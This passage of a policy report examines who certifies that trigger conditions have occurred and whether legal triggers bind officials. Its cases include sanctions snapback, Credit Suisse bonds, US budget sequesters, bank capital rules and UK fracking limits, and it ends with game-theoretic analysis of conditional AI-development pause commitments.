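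The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not proceed while the matter was uncertain, and most governments carried on as before. Pompeo's reading had some support in the text, which named the United States as a participant and had no provision for a participant to lose its status. But it had little effect because almost nobody who had to apply the sanctions accepted it. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

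France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the agreement, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They pointed to Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, although the agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. On 19 September, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions off, but nine countries voted against it and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions came back on the night of 27 September, and this time the UN Secretariat treated them as in force.

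Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European states' notification was void because those states had themselves broken the agreement by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Iran added that its own breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. In October 2025, Russia, China and Iran jointly declared that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had expired on the 18th, as originally scheduled.

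The three European states had a much stronger claim to be participants than the United States did, because they had never left. Opponents still contested the standing of the party alleging a breach, because the drafters had let that party's belief settle whether Iran was in breach, which made it pointless to contest the breach itself in the Council. No court had the task of ruling on standing, so each government decided for itself whether to apply the sanctions.

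### The Credit Suisse bonds

Credit Suisse's creditors were able to go to court. By 2023 the bank had issued additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a kind of contingent capital, with a nominal value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Their terms allowed the bank to write them off entirely after a "viability event". On 19 March 2023, as the government arranged for the rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the financial regulator FINMA ordered the write-off. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

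About 3,000 bondholders appealed. FINMA and UBS maintained that the contractual condition had occurred, because the terms referred to extraordinary state support and the state was providing it on a large scale. On 1 October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court disagreed in a lead case. According to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), Credit Suisse still met its requirements for capital (the margin between its assets and its debts) on the day of the write-off, and the public help served only to ensure liquidity (its ability to pay out what customers were withdrawing). The judges read the viability event as concerning capital, so Credit Suisse had not met the condition even though it was plainly collapsing.

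Besides relying on the contract, the government had amended an emergency ordinance on the day of the write-off to authorise FINMA to give such an order. The court found that this provision violated the constitution in several respects and that no other law provided the clear basis required for such a serious interference with property. It revoked the order but did not decide whether to reverse the write-off.

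According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINMA had also argued that no court could review its order because it was a political act of state security. The court rejected this outright. The argument would have given FINMA roughly the protection that American presidents have under *Bush & Co.*, when its independence was in doubt. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* reports the court's description of how closely politicians, FINMA and UBS worked together at the time. FINMA was certifying that the condition had been met while helping to arrange a rescue that depended on it.

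FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal, and so did UBS. The Federal Supreme Court then suspended the ruling's effect, so the bonds remain worthless for now (Mondaq, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The case was still pending on 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

Two other rulings suggest that the Supreme Court may be more sympathetic to the government. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that, in a shareholder's claim for damages, the court accepted that the conditions for using emergency law had existed in March 2023. In September 2026 it upheld the cancellation of bankers' bonuses and found the lower court's reading of the banking law too narrow, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. Neither ruling depended on the terms of the bonds, so the judges could accept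 that there was an emergency and still find that the viability event had not occurred.

### A certifier who can no longer certify

Dutch law allows a doctor to end the life of a patient who is no longer competent if the patient earlier asked for this in writing and the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. One woman with Alzheimer's disease wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home. A later version asked for it when she herself thought the time was right, and at her request, which left her to decide whether the condition had been met.

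By the time she entered a nursing home in 2016, aged 74, she could no longer make that judgement. She sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said it was too soon. Her doctor spoke to the family, consulted two independent physicians and concluded that the directive applied. In April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her and then gave the fatal injection. The woman moved during the procedure, and relatives held her while the doctor finished.

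The committee that reviews such deaths found that the doctor had not acted with due care, partly because the directive seemed to require a request from the woman herself. Disciplinary judges issued a reprimand, which an appeal tribunal reduced to a warning. A criminal court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court endorsed that result on 21 April 2020. It held that a doctor may interpret a directive in light of the patient's other known intentions, not only its literal words. It also held that whether the patient is suffering unbearably is a medical judgement for the doctor.

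A literal reading would have made the later directive almost useless, because a patient who can still judge that the time is right can usually ask for euthanasia directly. But this patient had replaced a condition that others could check with one that depended on her own opinion, and she may have meant to keep the decision for herself. The Court's approach lets the doctor decide in her place. She would have left less to interpret if she had named someone to decide for her, such as her husband, and specified how to treat later objections. The letters of last resort avoid this difficulty by leaving the submarine's commander to judge whether the condition has been met.

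### The arrival of artificial general intelligence

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for commercialising the company's "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licence. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler notes that the board had to consult Microsoft but still had a huge conflict of interest, since its finding could free the company from a commercial obligation.

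It is hard to prove to an outsider that the charter's definition has been met. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a 2024 report by The Information that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. Under that test, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The test concerns money rather than intelligence, but deciding whether a system is *able* to generate those profits still requires a forecast, unless everyone waits for the profits to arrive.

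The clause became more contentious as the models improved. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, by Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, describes a declaration by OpenAI's board as the one serious risk in the deal for Microsoft, whose access otherwise ran to 2030.

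An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reduced the board's power to declare AGI and the consequences of a declaration. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or how it would apply the definition of AGI.

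Under the published terms, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI but could not make one. This was sensible for a commercial clause, because declaring AGI would end OpenAI's payments, so the company had little reason to stay silent and some reason to declare too soon. With a danger trigger, the developer has a reason not to declare, since it would then have to pause or shut down, and a panel that waits for its declaration may never have anything to review. The panel would need the power to open an inquiry itself, or reports from someone inside the developer, such as an embedded evaluator.

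In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition and process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive but still ended in 2032, and OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The announcement does not say this explicitly, but the main rights that had depended on AGI now appear to have fixed dates or no longer exist. The companies never had to use the panel to settle whether AGI had arrived. They instead agreed on terms that made the question matter much less, an option open only to those who can jointly waive a trigger.

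### Choosing a certifier

The certifiers in these cases differed in how independent they were, what they knew, how fast they could act and who could put pressure on them.

| Certifier | Independence | Information | Speed | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, under the laws of 1810 and 1890 | Low: the finding served his own foreign policy | Diplomatic reports, sometimes misleading | Weeks or months | Congress, traders, foreign governments |
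| North Dakota's attorney general | Low: he also defended the ban in court | Complete, since the ruling was public | Four days | Voters and his party |
| A participant state, under Resolution 2231 | None: it was a party to the dispute | Inspectors' reports and its own intelligence | Immediate, with effect after 30 days | Allies and rivals |
| FINMA | Formal, but it was helping to arrange the rescue | Full access to the bank | One weekend | Extreme |
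| The Dutch doctor | Professional, but the same doctor carried out the act | Direct observation, colleagues and family | Weeks | The family, and possible prosecution |
| OpenAI's board, before October 2025 | Low: the company gained from a declaration | Full access to the models | Potentially immediate | Investors and Microsoft |
| The expert panel | Higher, though its members were unnamed | Probably whatever OpenAI showed it | Unknown | Both companies |

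People close to the facts usually have a stake in the finding, so certifiers are seldom both independent and well informed. A certifier with a stake can still be informative when the finding goes against their interest. For example, if a condition has a 10 per cent chance of having occurred, a neutral certifier might say yes in 90 per cent of cases where it has occurred and 5 per cent of cases where it has not. A certifier who gains from a yes might say yes in 95 and 50 per cent of those cases, respectively. After a yes, the chance that the condition has occurred is 67 per cent with the neutral certifier but only 17 per cent with the interested one. After a no, it is about 1 per cent with either. Townsend's principle of checking only self-serving claims therefore applies to certifiers too.

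The timing of that review matters as much as who conducts it. The North Dakota judge ruled the day before the ban was due to start, so he could correct the mistake before it affected any patient. The Swiss court took two and a half years, and the bondholders still do not know whether they will recover anything. No review could have undone the Dutch doctor's act. If the action is irreversible, an independent certifier should confirm that the condition has been met before anyone acts, even if this causes delay. If the action is a pause that can be lifted later with only moderate losses, a fast certifier with an interest in being cautious can impose it, and a slower, independent one can then decide whether it should continue.

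## Have automatic triggers in law bound the officials they were aimed at?

Even when officials agree that a condition has been met, they can avoid the action it requires by repealing the instruction, changing the threshold, or acting too late to help. Congress has used budget law since 1985 to try to force its later members to reduce deficits, and they have repeatedly escaped in these ways. American bank regulation and the British rules on shale gas are examples of triggers aimed at regulators and companies instead.

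### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

In 1985 the federal deficit reached $212 billion, or 5.1 per cent of GDP. Congress could not agree on how to shrink it, so it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to make its successors do so. The Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was above the limit (in most years, by more than $10 billion), the President had to order a sequester, an automatic cut spread evenly across every programme that the law did not exempt. Half had to come from defence. Phil Gramm, one of the three senators the Act was named after, later testified that he and his colleagues never wanted the cuts to happen, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's history *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). They wanted the threat to force a compromise.

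The law split certification among three offices. The President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office forecast the deficit each August. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed their figures and specified the cuts. The President then had to order exactly those cuts, and Congress had until October to avoid them by finding savings elsewhere.

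Opponents went to court at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided* reported that the plaintiffs were a group of congressmen led by Mike Synar and a union of federal employees, and that the Justice Department took their side. The union could sue because the act suspended cost-of-living increases its members were due. In July 1986, the Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs in *Bowsher v. Synar* because the act gave the executive task of specifying the cuts to the Comptroller General, whom only Congress could remove.

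The Court could have struck down the 1921 provisions on removing the Comptroller General and left the automatic cuts alone. It declined because the act that created the cuts included a substitute procedure in case a court rejected the original, and the justices concluded that Congress meant the substitute to take effect as written. Under the substitute, the forecast went to a joint committee, and the cuts needed a vote of both houses and the President's signature. The original procedure was hard to ignore because its cuts would take effect unless Congress acted to stop them, and the substitute lacked that feature.

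By then the first sequester had cut $11.7 billion from the 1986 budget, reducing covered defence programmes by 4.9 per cent and covered non-defence programmes by 4.3 per cent. Congress voted to let the cuts stand. This was the only significant sequester until 2013, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*.

In 1987 Congress restored the automatic trigger and made OMB's director responsible for certifying whether the deficit would exceed the target. This satisfied the Constitution, because the President can dismiss the director, but it left the decision to the staff of a President who would usually prefer to avoid the cuts. The same law raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

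A second weakness was that the law tested only the deficit forecast in late summer, adjusted for new legislation, and not the actual result. If the economy then did worse than forecast, no further cut followed. Officials could also lower the measured deficit by moving a payment outside the measured year or selling assets for one-time revenue. The 1990 deficit was about $221 billion, according to the government's historical tables, more than twice that year's target of $100 billion. Some of the excess was the cost of rescuing the thrifts, so optimism was not the only cause, but the trigger could not respond to any of it.

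OMB could no longer produce a forecast that met the deficit limit for 1991. In October 1990 it projected a deficit of $147.3 billion, against a limit of $64 billion. Closing the gap through automatic cuts would have taken 34.7 per cent from the defence programmes covered and 31.6 per cent from the others. President George H.W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. The law that carried it out adjusted the targets for changes in the economy, so that they would no longer bind if Congress kept to new spending rules. Gramm could fairly claim that the threat of cuts had worked, since it pushed officials to compromise, but they also used the compromise to remove the threat.

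### A warning about Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, gets its money from payroll taxes, premiums and the Treasury's general revenue. A 2003 law requires its trustees to forecast each year whether general revenue, as the law defines it, will exceed 45 per cent of the programme's spending in that year or any of the next six. If they forecast this two years in a row, they must issue a funding warning. The President then has to send Congress a bill in response within 15 days of the next budget, and Congress has to consider it under accelerated procedures. Congress does not have to pass the bill, and spending is not cut automatically if it doesn't.

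The Medicare trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). President George W. Bush sent one bill in response, in February 2008. The House of Representatives suspended its accelerated procedures that July, and did so again for the whole of the next Congress. No President had sent another bill by April 2022. The trustees' 2026 report contained their ninth warning in a row, according to McDermott+'s *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare's financial status*.

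Presidents of both parties have treated the duty to send a bill as advice. They argue that Congress cannot order the President to recommend anything, because the Constitution lets him recommend whatever measures he judges "necessary and expedient". The Congressional Research Service finds this unconvincing, since a President who must send a bill can still choose what it recommends. No court has accepted the broad version of the presidents' claim. Bush made the same objection when he signed the law, but he still sent a bill.

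Even if a President had obeyed the law, the Treasury might have gained little, because the ratio is a poor measure of what the law was meant to protect. In 2012, general revenue covered 50.5 per cent of spending. The table shows three ways to bring that share down to 45 per cent.

| Change | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Raise payroll taxes | $32.5 billion |
| Cut hospital spending | $59.0 billion |
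| Cut spending on doctors and outpatients | $108.2 billion |

Raising payroll taxes would not have saved the Treasury any general revenue, because those taxes go into a separate hospital fund. Cutting care by doctors and outpatient departments would have saved general revenue, which pays for about three-quarters of that care, but it would also have reduced the premiums that count on the other side of the ratio. A government that wanted only to end the warning would therefore have found it easiest to raise payroll taxes, which would have done the least about the problem.

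### The pay-as-you-go scorecards

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 has the automatic cut that the Medicare warning lacks. OMB keeps two running totals, called scorecards, of what new laws on taxes and benefits add to the deficit, one averaged over five years and the other over ten. For example, laws that add $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten put $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. If either scorecard shows a debit for the current budget year when Congress finishes its annual session, the President has 14 working days to order cuts that eliminate the larger debit.

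No President has ever had to order the automatic spending cuts in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 for which Congress left all or part of the budgetary effects off the scorecards, and five more that erased existing balances. Together, these laws removed about $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard.

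Not all of that was evasion, because the 2010 act itself exempts emergencies and, for its first two years, let Congress extend certain existing tax cuts and Medicare payments. These original exemptions account for $2.48 trillion, much of it pandemic relief, and an escape clause for emergencies is sensible. But the other four-fifths came from later laws in which Congress declared that the rule would not apply.

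A party that passes a law alone through reconciliation will usually need its opponents' help to avoid the cuts that the law triggers. Reconciliation is a procedure that avoids the usual need for 60 votes in the Senate, and majority parties often use it to pass their largest tax and spending laws. *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that reconciliation bills may not contain provisions that leave spending and revenue unchanged, so a pay-as-you-go waiver could be struck out unless 60 senators voted to keep it.

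When a new law would have triggered automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, its opponents have always agreed to block the cuts. In 2017 a separate law exempted the Republican tax cuts. In 2021 the cost of the Democrats' American Rescue Plan went onto the scorecards used to trigger cuts, but Congress moved the resulting debit from 2022 to 2023, then to 2025, and erased it in December 2024. Opponents of the original laws had a strong reason to let the cuts happen and blame the other party, but the cuts would have hit Medicare and other programmes that their own voters used.

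The latest cancellation was the largest. The Republicans' tax and spending law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained no waiver, and in August the Congressional Budget Office (2025) noted that OMB would have to enter its cost on the scorecards. OMB later put the cost of that year's laws at $2.6 trillion through 2030, a debit of $529 billion a year. According to *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, this would have meant cuts of up to $200 billion, less than the debit because the PAYGO law exempts or protects so much spending. In November 2025, however, the law that ended a long government shutdown also set both scorecards to zero. OMB (2026) reported in January that no order was required, and its *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) still showed only zeros in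 June.

In a narrow sense, nobody has ever disobeyed this trigger. It applies when the scorecard shows a debit at the end of the session, and no such debit has ever required a cut, because the officials the law was meant to restrain can change the scorecard and have always done so in time.

### The cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 had the simplest condition. Congress set up a joint committee to write a bill that would reduce deficits over ten years. If no committee bill reducing them by more than $1.2 trillion had become law by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would follow. Anyone could see whether a bill had passed, without a forecast or an estimate of the deficit.

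The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) explains how the cuts were calculated. The act took the $1.2 trillion and subtracted 18 per cent for the interest the government would save by borrowing less. That left $984 billion, or $109.3 billion a year for nine years, split equally between defence and everything else.

The committee failed to agree. Congress postponed the cuts from January to March 2013 and reduced that year's amount by $24 billion, to about $85 billion, before they took effect. In the report that imposed them, OMB called the cuts "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that nobody had intended to use. The President and both parties had said they wanted something better, but Republicans would not accept higher taxes and Democrats would not accept savings from benefits alone. As with the sanctions on Iran, the default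 prevailed because its opponents lacked the votes for an alternative.

Members of Congress voted to ease the automatic cuts when they agreed on a particular case. In April 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration sent air traffic controllers home without pay to save money, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week Congress passed a law letting the agency use other funds. People who lost preschool places or home-delivered meals that spring got no comparable relief.

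The more lasting changes concerned spending that Congress approves each year, such as defence and research. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists the amounts by which Congress raised the limits:

| Law | Increase in the first year covered | Increase in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $45 billion | about $18 billion |
| 2015 | $50 billion | $30 billion |
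| 2018 | $143 billion | $153 billion |
| 2019 | $168 billion | $153 billion |

By 2018, then, the annual increase was larger than the whole annual cut of $109.3 billion.

By contrast, the cuts to mandatory spending, which continues without an annual vote, have taken effect every year since 2013, except when Medicare's were suspended during the pandemic. Congress has extended them ten times. They now run to 2032, and for Medicare into 2033. OMB expects them to total $38.24 billion in fiscal 2027. The cuts were meant to be intolerable, but they have survived because legislators found them mild enough to accept. About three-quarters of mandatory spending is exempt, and Medicare loses only 2 per cent. Extending the cuts also helps legislators, because each extension counts as a future saving, which Congress has often used to offset higher current spending on paper.

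### Banks that ran out of capital

During the savings and loan crisis, supervisors let failing institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a set of triggers, called prompt corrective action, that specified what supervisors must do as a bank's capital fell.

Under the original rules, a bank was undercapitalised if its total capital fell below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets or its core capital fell below 4 per cent. It then had to limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If total capital fell below 6 per cent or core capital below 3 per cent, the supervisor had to go further, for instance by making the bank sell shares or accept a merger. If tangible equity fell to 2 per cent of total assets, the supervisor had 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, unless it and the federal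 deposit insurer agreed that another action would work better. Later rules raised some of these thresholds but kept the 2 per cent limit.

In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office involved in *Bowsher*, reviewed how the scheme had performed in the financial crisis that began in 2007. More than 300 banks had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Supervisors had used the scheme ten times as often as before the crisis. But every bank that went through it for lack of capital and then failed caused the fund a loss, and these losses were about as large, as a share of the bank's assets, as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

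The GAO blamed the use of reported capital as the measure. A bank largely decides when to admit that an asset has lost value, so its reported capital can be too high. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and debts of 95, so that its capital appears to be 5 per cent. If its loans would fetch only 90, it is already insolvent by 5, and the supervisor's last deadline has not begun to run. By the time the bank writes the loans down, closing it promptly can only limit a loss that has already occurred. The GAO found that asset quality and liquidity helped to predict failure earlier. Supervisors had often noticed such problems in time and had the power to act on them, but did not consistently use it.

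The scheme did not get supervisors to act before the money was gone, but it may still have been useful. Most of the officials and experts the GAO consulted thought it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and supervisors might have waited even longer without it. Banks that failed before the scheme could be applied may also have differed from the others in ways that affect the comparison.

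The trigger did worse in the bank failures of 2023, when it never fired. Silicon Valley Bank held long-term bonds that had lost about $15 billion in value as interest rates rose, nearly as much as its entire equity of $16 billion. Accounting rules let it ignore most of this loss as long as it planned to keep the bonds, so it counted as well capitalised. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning. The scheme allowed 90 days for its last step and made no provision for a bank that failed in two days.

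The GAO reported in 2024 that supervisors had again seen weaknesses early but been slow to escalate their response. It suggested that Congress consider adding triggers that do not depend on capital and would require forceful action against unsafe practices before they cause damage. The 1991 law had moved in that direction by requiring standards for earnings and asset quality, among other things. In 1994 Congress let supervisors issue those standards as guidelines, which left them much of the discretion the law was meant to remove.

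### Tremors in Lancashire

Few triggers have been as easy to monitor as the British limit on earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing, in which a company pumps fluid into shale at high pressure to release gas. In 2011 Cuadrilla caused tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 near Blackpool, and the government stopped the work. It allowed fracturing to resume the following year under a "traffic light" rule, which required the operator to stop and reduce the pressure in the well if pumping set off a tremor of 0.5 or more. Cuadrilla's consultants had proposed a limit of 1.7, but the government's independent experts recommended 0.5 because they wanted to stop the work well before anyone felt a tremor.

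Seismometers around the site recorded tremors continuously, and the British Geological Survey published them on its website, usually within hours. So residents and journalists could see that the limit had been passed, and would have noticed if the pumps had kept running.

Cuadrilla began fracturing at Preston New Road, also in Lancashire, in October 2018. On 26 October a magnitude 0.8 tremor halted work for 18 hours, as the company's approved plan required. A magnitude 1.1 tremor halted it again three days later, and the largest tremor of that year, in December, measured 1.5. Cuadrilla obeyed the trigger each time, at considerable expense, but complained that the limit made it impossible to test the well properly. It asked for a review, noting that parts of Canada did not require a halt until magnitude 4. The government refused and left the limit unchanged.

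The rule still did not prevent the larger tremors it was meant to prevent. Cuadrilla started on a second well in August 2019, and a tremor of magnitude 1.6 halted the work on 21 August. Pumping resumed and last took place on the 23rd, but a tremor of 2.1 followed on the 24th and one of 2.9, felt across the county, on the 26th. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the ground movement in the last tremor was about 250 times as large as at the 0.5 limit (10 to the power of 2.4). The rule depended on small tremors giving warning of large ones and on tremors stopping when the pumps did, and neither was reliable enough at this well.

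The regulator suspended fracturing at the site and concluded that it could not predict how large such tremors would be. On 2 November 2019 ministers announced a moratorium for the whole of England, though no rule obliged them to. A general election was six weeks away and fracturing was unpopular, so we can't say that the traffic light alone explains the moratorium, but the published record of tremors made the case for it easy to explain.

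The moratorium was to last unless compelling new evidence showed that fracking was safe. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, citing the need for domestic energy. On the same day, the government published a British Geological Survey review which said that predicting the tremors was still a scientific challenge. The condition for lifting the moratorium had not been met, but it was only ministerial policy, so a new prime minister could set it aside. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium the next month, before anyone had fracked another well.

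### What the triggers that held have in common

Cheap, public measurement cannot be enough by itself to make a trigger binding. The pay-as-you-go scorecards and the Medicare trustees' forecasts are both public, yet the triggers tied to them have not bound Congress. It seems to matter more whether the people a trigger is meant to bind can change the measurement. Congress can set a scorecard to zero, and a bank can delay writing down a loan, but Cuadrilla could not change the British Geological Survey's records.

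The Budget Control Act's automatic cuts went ahead by default in 2013 because each party wanted a different replacement for them. An automatic default didn't protect the pay-as-you-go cuts, because both parties preferred no cuts at all. They were free to cancel the cuts together, since Congress can't prevent its successors from changing an ordinary statute.

The size of the triggered action fits the record better as an explanation. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, Congress let a cut of less than 5 per cent stand but rewrote the law when the cut reached a third. The 2 per cent cut to Medicare has survived for more than a decade, whereas pay-as-you-go cuts of up to $200 billion have never taken effect. An 18-hour halt cost Cuadrilla money but did not end its business. Threatening an unbearable action may be a good way to force a bargain, as in 1990, but it is a poor way to ensure that the action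 is carried out.

The right to sue or complain has mostly helped people whom the triggered action would hurt. Federal employees got the first version of Gramm-Rudman-Hollings struck down because they could show they had lost money. Delayed airline passengers complained and got air traffic controllers back to work. Future taxpayers, who stood to gain from lower deficits, could not sue and had no immediate disruption to complain about. The residents near Preston New Road were unusual because they stood to gain from the halt, lived close together and could feel the tremors when the rule failed.

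These six cases do not establish what caused a trigger to hold. They are well-known cases chosen because they left good records, and they differ in too many ways at once. The fracturing rule bound a company that could not change the law, while the budget triggers bound the legislature that wrote them, and that difference alone might explain the results. Counting how often the action followed also misses a trigger's deterrent effect. Some bills may never have come to a vote because they would have put a debit on the scorecard, but nobody has a list of those bills.

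| Trigger | Measured quantity and threshold | Required action | Did it fire? | Did the action follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1985 | Forecast deficit above a yearly limit, usually by more than $10 billion | Across-the-board cuts | Yes, including for 1986 and 1991 | In 1986, yes. For 1991, a negotiated plan replaced the cuts |
| Medicare funding warning, 2003 | General revenue forecast to exceed 45% of spending within seven years, two reports running | A presidential bill, considered quickly | Yes, every year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2026 | One bill, in 2008, which Congress did not take up |
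| Pay-as-you-go, 2010 | Any debit on either scorecard at the end of a session | Across-the-board cuts to mandatory spending | No, because Congress excluded, postponed or erased the debits | Never |
| Budget Control Act, 2011 | No law saving more than $1.2 trillion by 15 January 2012 | Cuts of $109.3 billion a year for nine years | Yes | Yes, from March 2013. Congress later reversed the cuts to annual spending and extended the others |
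| Prompt corrective action, 1991 | Capital ratios, with a final threshold of 2% tangible equity | Restrictions, then closure within 90 days | Often after 2007, but not for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 | Generally, but too late to prevent losses |
| Fracturing limit, 2012 | A tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more | Stop pumping and reduce pressure | Repeatedly in 2018 and 2019 | Yes, but a tremor of 2.9 came after pumping had stopped |

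## Can a commitment be made conditional on what rivals do?

A developer that stops when its trigger fires may lose its lead to a company that has no trigger or ignores its own. To avoid this, the developer can promise to pause only if its rivals also pause.

### The pause game

Suppose that two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs are illustrative, and A's comes first.

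| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But whatever the other does, each does better by racing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing alone is less attractive if the racer would suffer from any disaster it caused. Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 2 instead of 4. Each developer then wants to do whatever the other does, so a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria. A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. Reassuring each developer that the other will pause could therefore be enough to bring about a joint pause. The same reassurance would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that was certain its rival would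 pause would still race.

Suppose each developer in the prisoner's dilemma can also sign a binding promise to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. If both sign and pause, each gets 3. A developer that instead races without signing gets only 1, because its rival then races too, so neither wants to back out. Both racing is still an equilibrium, because a developer gains nothing by signing if its rival will race regardless. But signing is at least as good as racing unless the rival would pause unconditionally, in which case racing is better.

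The promise removes the payoff of 4 only if A finds out that B is racing in time to respond. Otherwise B can sign, race in secret and still get the 4. If q is the probability that a rival that claims to have paused really has, A expects 3q from joining the pause and 1 from refusing, so it should join if q is above one third. If being overtaken is a catastrophe worth −6 instead of 0, q must be above 78 per cent. A developer that is more afraid of falling behind therefore needs a more reliable way to check what its rival is doing.

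### Promises that refer to each other

"I pause if you pause" also has a logical gap, because two sides that both sign it keep their word whether both pause or both race. Some other pairs of promises are impossible to keep. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B promises to do the opposite of A, one of them must break its promise whether they choose the same or differently.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this circularity with a model in which each player chooses a commitment device, which fixes what that player will do given the device the other has chosen. For example, A might sign the text "pause if B has signed this same text, and otherwise race". Both players' texts exist before either acts, so comparing them settles what each must do. Signing is voluntary, and a player can choose to decide later instead.

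Their theorem shows that, in two-player games, a single collection of simple devices can support every feasible and individually rational outcome in equilibrium. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other were trying to minimize its payoff. In the pause game, either developer can secure a payoff of 1 by racing, so the joint pause qualifies.

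Conditional promises can also sustain some very unequal outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both developers pause or B pauses alone. A gets 3.5 on average and B gets 1.5, which B would still accept if the alternative were a race worth 1. Conditional promises can therefore sustain cooperation without settling its terms, so two developers who both want a pause may each hold out for terms that favor them.

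The theorem assumes that each side can read the other's commitment and rely on it. Computer programs that can inspect one another's code come close to meeting this assumption, and researchers have studied conditional commitments between such "mutually transparent" agents. Rivals can read a company's safety policy, but they can rely on it less, because the board can rewrite it and its text is no proof that the staff will follow it.

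Private knowledge also limits what conditional commitments can achieve. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to players who know things their rivals do not. The achievable outcomes must then also give each player a reason to be honest. This matters if only A knows how close its model is to a dangerous capability. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes devices that disclose private information conditionally. Two developers might use one to exchange test results that neither would hand over alone, though they would still need to trust that the results were genuine.

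### Punishing the innocent

Businesses that fix prices faced this problem long before AI developers did. The standard analysis is Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 paper, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that another firm is cheating or only that demand is weak.

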